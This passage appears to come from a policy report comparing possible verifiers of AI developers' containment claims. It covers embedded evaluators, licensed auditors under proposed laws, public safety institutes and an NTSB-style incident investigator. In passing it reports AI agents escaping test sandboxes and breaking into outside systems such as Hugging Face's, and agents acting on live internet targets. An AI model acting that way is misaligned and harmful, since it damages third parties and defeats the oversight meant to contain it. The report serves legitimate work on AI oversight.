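METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such terms work in practice. METR could freely share its main conclusions on risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing. The assessment concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is probably among the company's most commercially sensitive subjects.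 Evidence about firewalls and test runs should need fewer redactions, because rivals gain little from it.

Unusually, Apollo's terms at OpenAI bar it from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that nobody was watching the alarms during a run, but the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

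Employees also have to feel safe talking to a verifier. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but this would help only if employees also had clear written permission to answer questions.

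### How independent embedded evaluators are

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it probably earns more when Anthropic's products sell well. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

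Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also unclear. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like a contractor's. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

METR doesn't charge developers for its assessments and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, which gives it unusual freedom to refuse bad terms. It still needs developers' cooperation, and it acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

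METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and concludes that METR is no meaningful check. That conclusion goes too far, because METR has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI and has openly stated what Anthropic removed. But a company that expected a damaging report could still end the arrangement first.

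METR also has to protect what it learns. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. Working on the developer's own machines, as METR's team at Anthropic can, reduces this risk but leaves the evidence under the developer's control.

### Licensed auditors

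A government can use licensing to decide which auditors are qualified to check developers. AB 1405, a California bill from 2025, proposed a public register in which AI auditors would enrol with a state agency and people could report auditors for misconduct. Registration would make auditors easier to identify and discipline, but it wouldn't give them access to a developer's logs.

SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. If that certifier had missed a fault in a test environment, a victim like Hugging Face might have found it harder to win compensation.

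Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028. How much the audits reveal about containment will depend on what auditors must examine.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, separates two kinds of check. The first is an annual audit of whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework. The auditor would have timely access to the necessary records, systems and staff, but the developer could forbid copying or require the auditor to work on the premises. The developer would publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. If the framework contained no promise about sandboxes, the auditor would have little reason to test them.

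The second check would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, including for models they use only internally. At least every six months, the organisation would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The organisation would also have to describe any material limits on its access.

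The bill gives these verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that this lets verifiers compete and improve their methods without Congress writing a single method into law. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill for a similar reason.

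But these verifiers would apply a standard for catastrophic risk, with the same high thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the state laws. A verifier could reasonably approve a developer whose test machines were online by mistake if it thought the likely result was a break-in at a company like Hugging Face. The Commerce Department could close this gap by including connection tests in the minimum requirements for assessments. The bill was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

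*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) makes the fullest case for such bodies. Freedman heads Fathom, and Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. They argue that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. They also expect a market for verification to draw expertise out of the AI companies and give insurers evidence they can trust.

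Their claim that the public knows about the hacks only because the companies chose to disclose them is too strong. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and journalists uncovered the cases at Meta and Google. The claim does fit Anthropic's case, where the victims had not noticed the break-ins. A licensed verifier with access to Anthropic's records might have found them months earlier if it had searched the runs in Irregular's environment.

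Freedman and Hadfield also compare AI developers with Boeing, drug companies and listed companies, none of which makes the final judgment on its own work. The Boeing comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because it shows that an outside institution with legal powers can still rely on the company it oversees. US regulators let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft, including the 737 MAX, two of which later crashed.

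### Who should choose and pay the verifier

Financial audit is the nearest precedent, because a listed company also pays the auditor who checks its claims. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from selling it other services than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under the Act, auditors of listed companies can't sell their clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping, and the partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires and pays the auditor. A public oversight board, funded by a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, inspects the auditors.

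By these rules, Irregular could not verify an environment it had built, and Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would at least need close examination. METR would satisfy the rules on fees better than those on personal ties. The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this model. It would bar a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. The Commerce Department would write further conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers, but the developer would still choose its verifier from the licensed ones.

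Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 on a trial that instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

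A second team can repeat a containment check, such as a connection test, just as it can repeat a pollution reading. Developers could pay a compulsory fee in proportion to their size, and a regulator could use the money to assign licensed verifiers and send a second verifier to repeat some of the tests. The main obstacle is that only a handful of qualified verifiers are available, so rotating them every year or two would be more practical than drawing them at random.

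### Public bodies

Taxpayers fund public institutes, so a developer can't withhold their fees. Whether they can obtain evidence and publish it varies a great deal.

The UK's AISI probably has the best mix of skill and openness. It tests frontier models itself and published a detailed account of its own failure in July, when agents in a test acted against real targets on the live internet. But it depends on developers for access and has no legal power to demand logs. The July failure also shows that a public verifier's environment needs checking. AISI investigated that failure itself, much as a developer would.

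The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, is AISI's American counterpart and also works with developers by voluntary agreement. In 2025 it found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, evidence that it has skills a containment check requires. CAISI and AISI could inspect each other's test environments, so that neither would be checking its own work. However, a developer might hesitate to volunteer evidence to CAISI because the Commerce Department suspended access to two of Anthropic's models in June.

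The NSA has deep experience in breaking into computer systems and keeping secrets, but it is a poor choice for informing the public, since it publishes little and even its criteria for covered models are classified. It also has a conflict of interest. A verifier that learns of an unpatched flaw from a transcript should report it to the software's maker, but the US government sometimes keeps such flaws secret so that its own agencies can use them. CISA is better suited to reporting flaws because it warns companies about them, but it has no general power to inspect AI developers.

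The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four, if the AI Act covers the test. It lacks staff, but it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The public would still learn little, because the Act requires confidentiality.

### An accident investigator

Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body for AI incidents modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). According to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, the NTSB is an independent agency that Congress has charged with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant events in other kinds of transport. It can subpoena evidence. It does not regulate airlines or punish anyone, and its conclusions about the cause of an accident can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A similar rule for AI incidents would ease developers' fear that candour leads to liability, while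 still allowing lawsuits based on other evidence.

NTSB investigators spent a year on a midair collision, published more than 19,000 pages of evidence and issued 50 recommendations, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on OpenAI's premises. But an investigator like the NTSB can't force anyone to act on its advice. The NTSB complained in a letter that a bill in Congress would not fully carry out its recommendations.

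One objection to a full agency is its cost. The NTSB keeps specialists available day and night and spends most of its budget on staff, and AI researchers can earn far more in industry than in government. That expense would be hard to justify for the number of serious cases known from 2026. A small permanent team that could call in outside specialists would cost much less.

Developers would also object that investigators might expose trade secrets or dangerous details. US aviation law offers a partial answer, since it bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings but lets it publish written transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI investigator could similarly keep the full records and publish the relevant passages, with credentials and unpatched flaws removed. The investigator, not the developer, would decide what to remove.

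Expertise is harder to find, because the people who understand a developer's systems best work for the developer. The NTSB has the same problem with aircraft, so it lets manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers to the inquiry, but it excludes their lawyers and reaches its conclusions alone. Under such rules, OpenAI's engineers could have explained the package mirror, while the investigators chose which dates and transcripts to review.

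In 2021 the United States created a similar body for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled partly on the NTSB and with members from government and industry. In 2024 the board published a severe report on how Chinese hackers had got into Microsoft's email service. But it had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for Microsoft's competitors. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members in January 2025, while they were investigating attacks on telephone companies. An AI investigator would therefore need a basis in law, full-time staff, and protection against dismissal during an inquiry.

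A verifier would also need to be told about incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. This would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. GovAI points out that the EU requires developers to report serious incidents but doesn't require anyone to arrange an outside investigation. Some US states may act before there is a federal body. StateScoop describes a guide that could help states learn from AI incidents and that presents investigating them as the next phase of AI governance.

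### Whether audits and investigations need different verifiers

Auditing containment and investigating escapes require many of the same skills, and an embedded evaluator who already knows the systems could start investigating at once. But investigators of a serious escape need to find out why earlier checks missed the fault, so an auditor who had approved the sandbox would be investigating its own mistake. Similarly, Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because an accident may be partly the regulator's fault.

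METR's work at Anthropic comes close to the problem of a verifier judging its own approval. METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents in March 2026, reviewed parts of its risk reports, and is now investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models. The earlier work did not cover Irregular's environment, so METR isn't investigating a setup it approved. After a future escape it might be, because its staff now work inside Anthropic.

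At least for serious incidents, the investigator should therefore be a different organisation from the routine verifier. The verifier can still help the investigator by securing evidence. For example, an embedded evaluator with the right to copy records before any repair could have saved the agents' messages that OpenAI erased when it replaced its package mirror.

### The candidates compared

The table applies the six requirements to containment claims. The entries for licensed verifiers follow the FRONTIER Act, and those for the accident investigator assume it would have powers like the NTSB's.

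| Verifier | Money and appointment | Power to obtain evidence | Technical skill | Freedom to publish | Protection of secrets | Secure testing of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial evaluator, such as Irregular | Weak. The developer chooses and pays | Set by contract | High | Low | Good commercial reasons to protect them | Irregular's machines were online by mistake |
| Embedded non-profit, such as METR | No fee, but the developer invites it | Broad at Anthropic, but revocable | High, with few staff | Good for conclusions, limited for evidence | Two security incidents in 2026, with no known loss of sensitive data | Needs an outside check |
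| Licensed verifier | Conflict rules, but the developer still chooses | Strong, by law | Licence requires it | Reports go to the government | Security rules apply | Licence could require it |
| UK AISI | Public money | Voluntary access | High | Good | Government security rules | Failed in July 2026 |
| CAISI | Public money, under a department that can restrict models | Voluntary access | High | Moderate | Government security rules | Needs an outside check |
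| NSA | Public money, but may want to keep software flaws secret | Voluntary access before release | Very high in hacking | Very low | Very strong | Hard for outsiders to check |
| EU AI Office | Public money | Strong, if the AI Act covers the test | Limited staff, but can appoint experts | Low | Confidentiality duty | Depends on the experts it appoints |
| Federal accident investigator | Public money, with independence set by law | Strong, by subpoena | Would have to recruit and borrow it | High | Would need rules like those for cockpit recordings | Would need an outside check before re-running a model |
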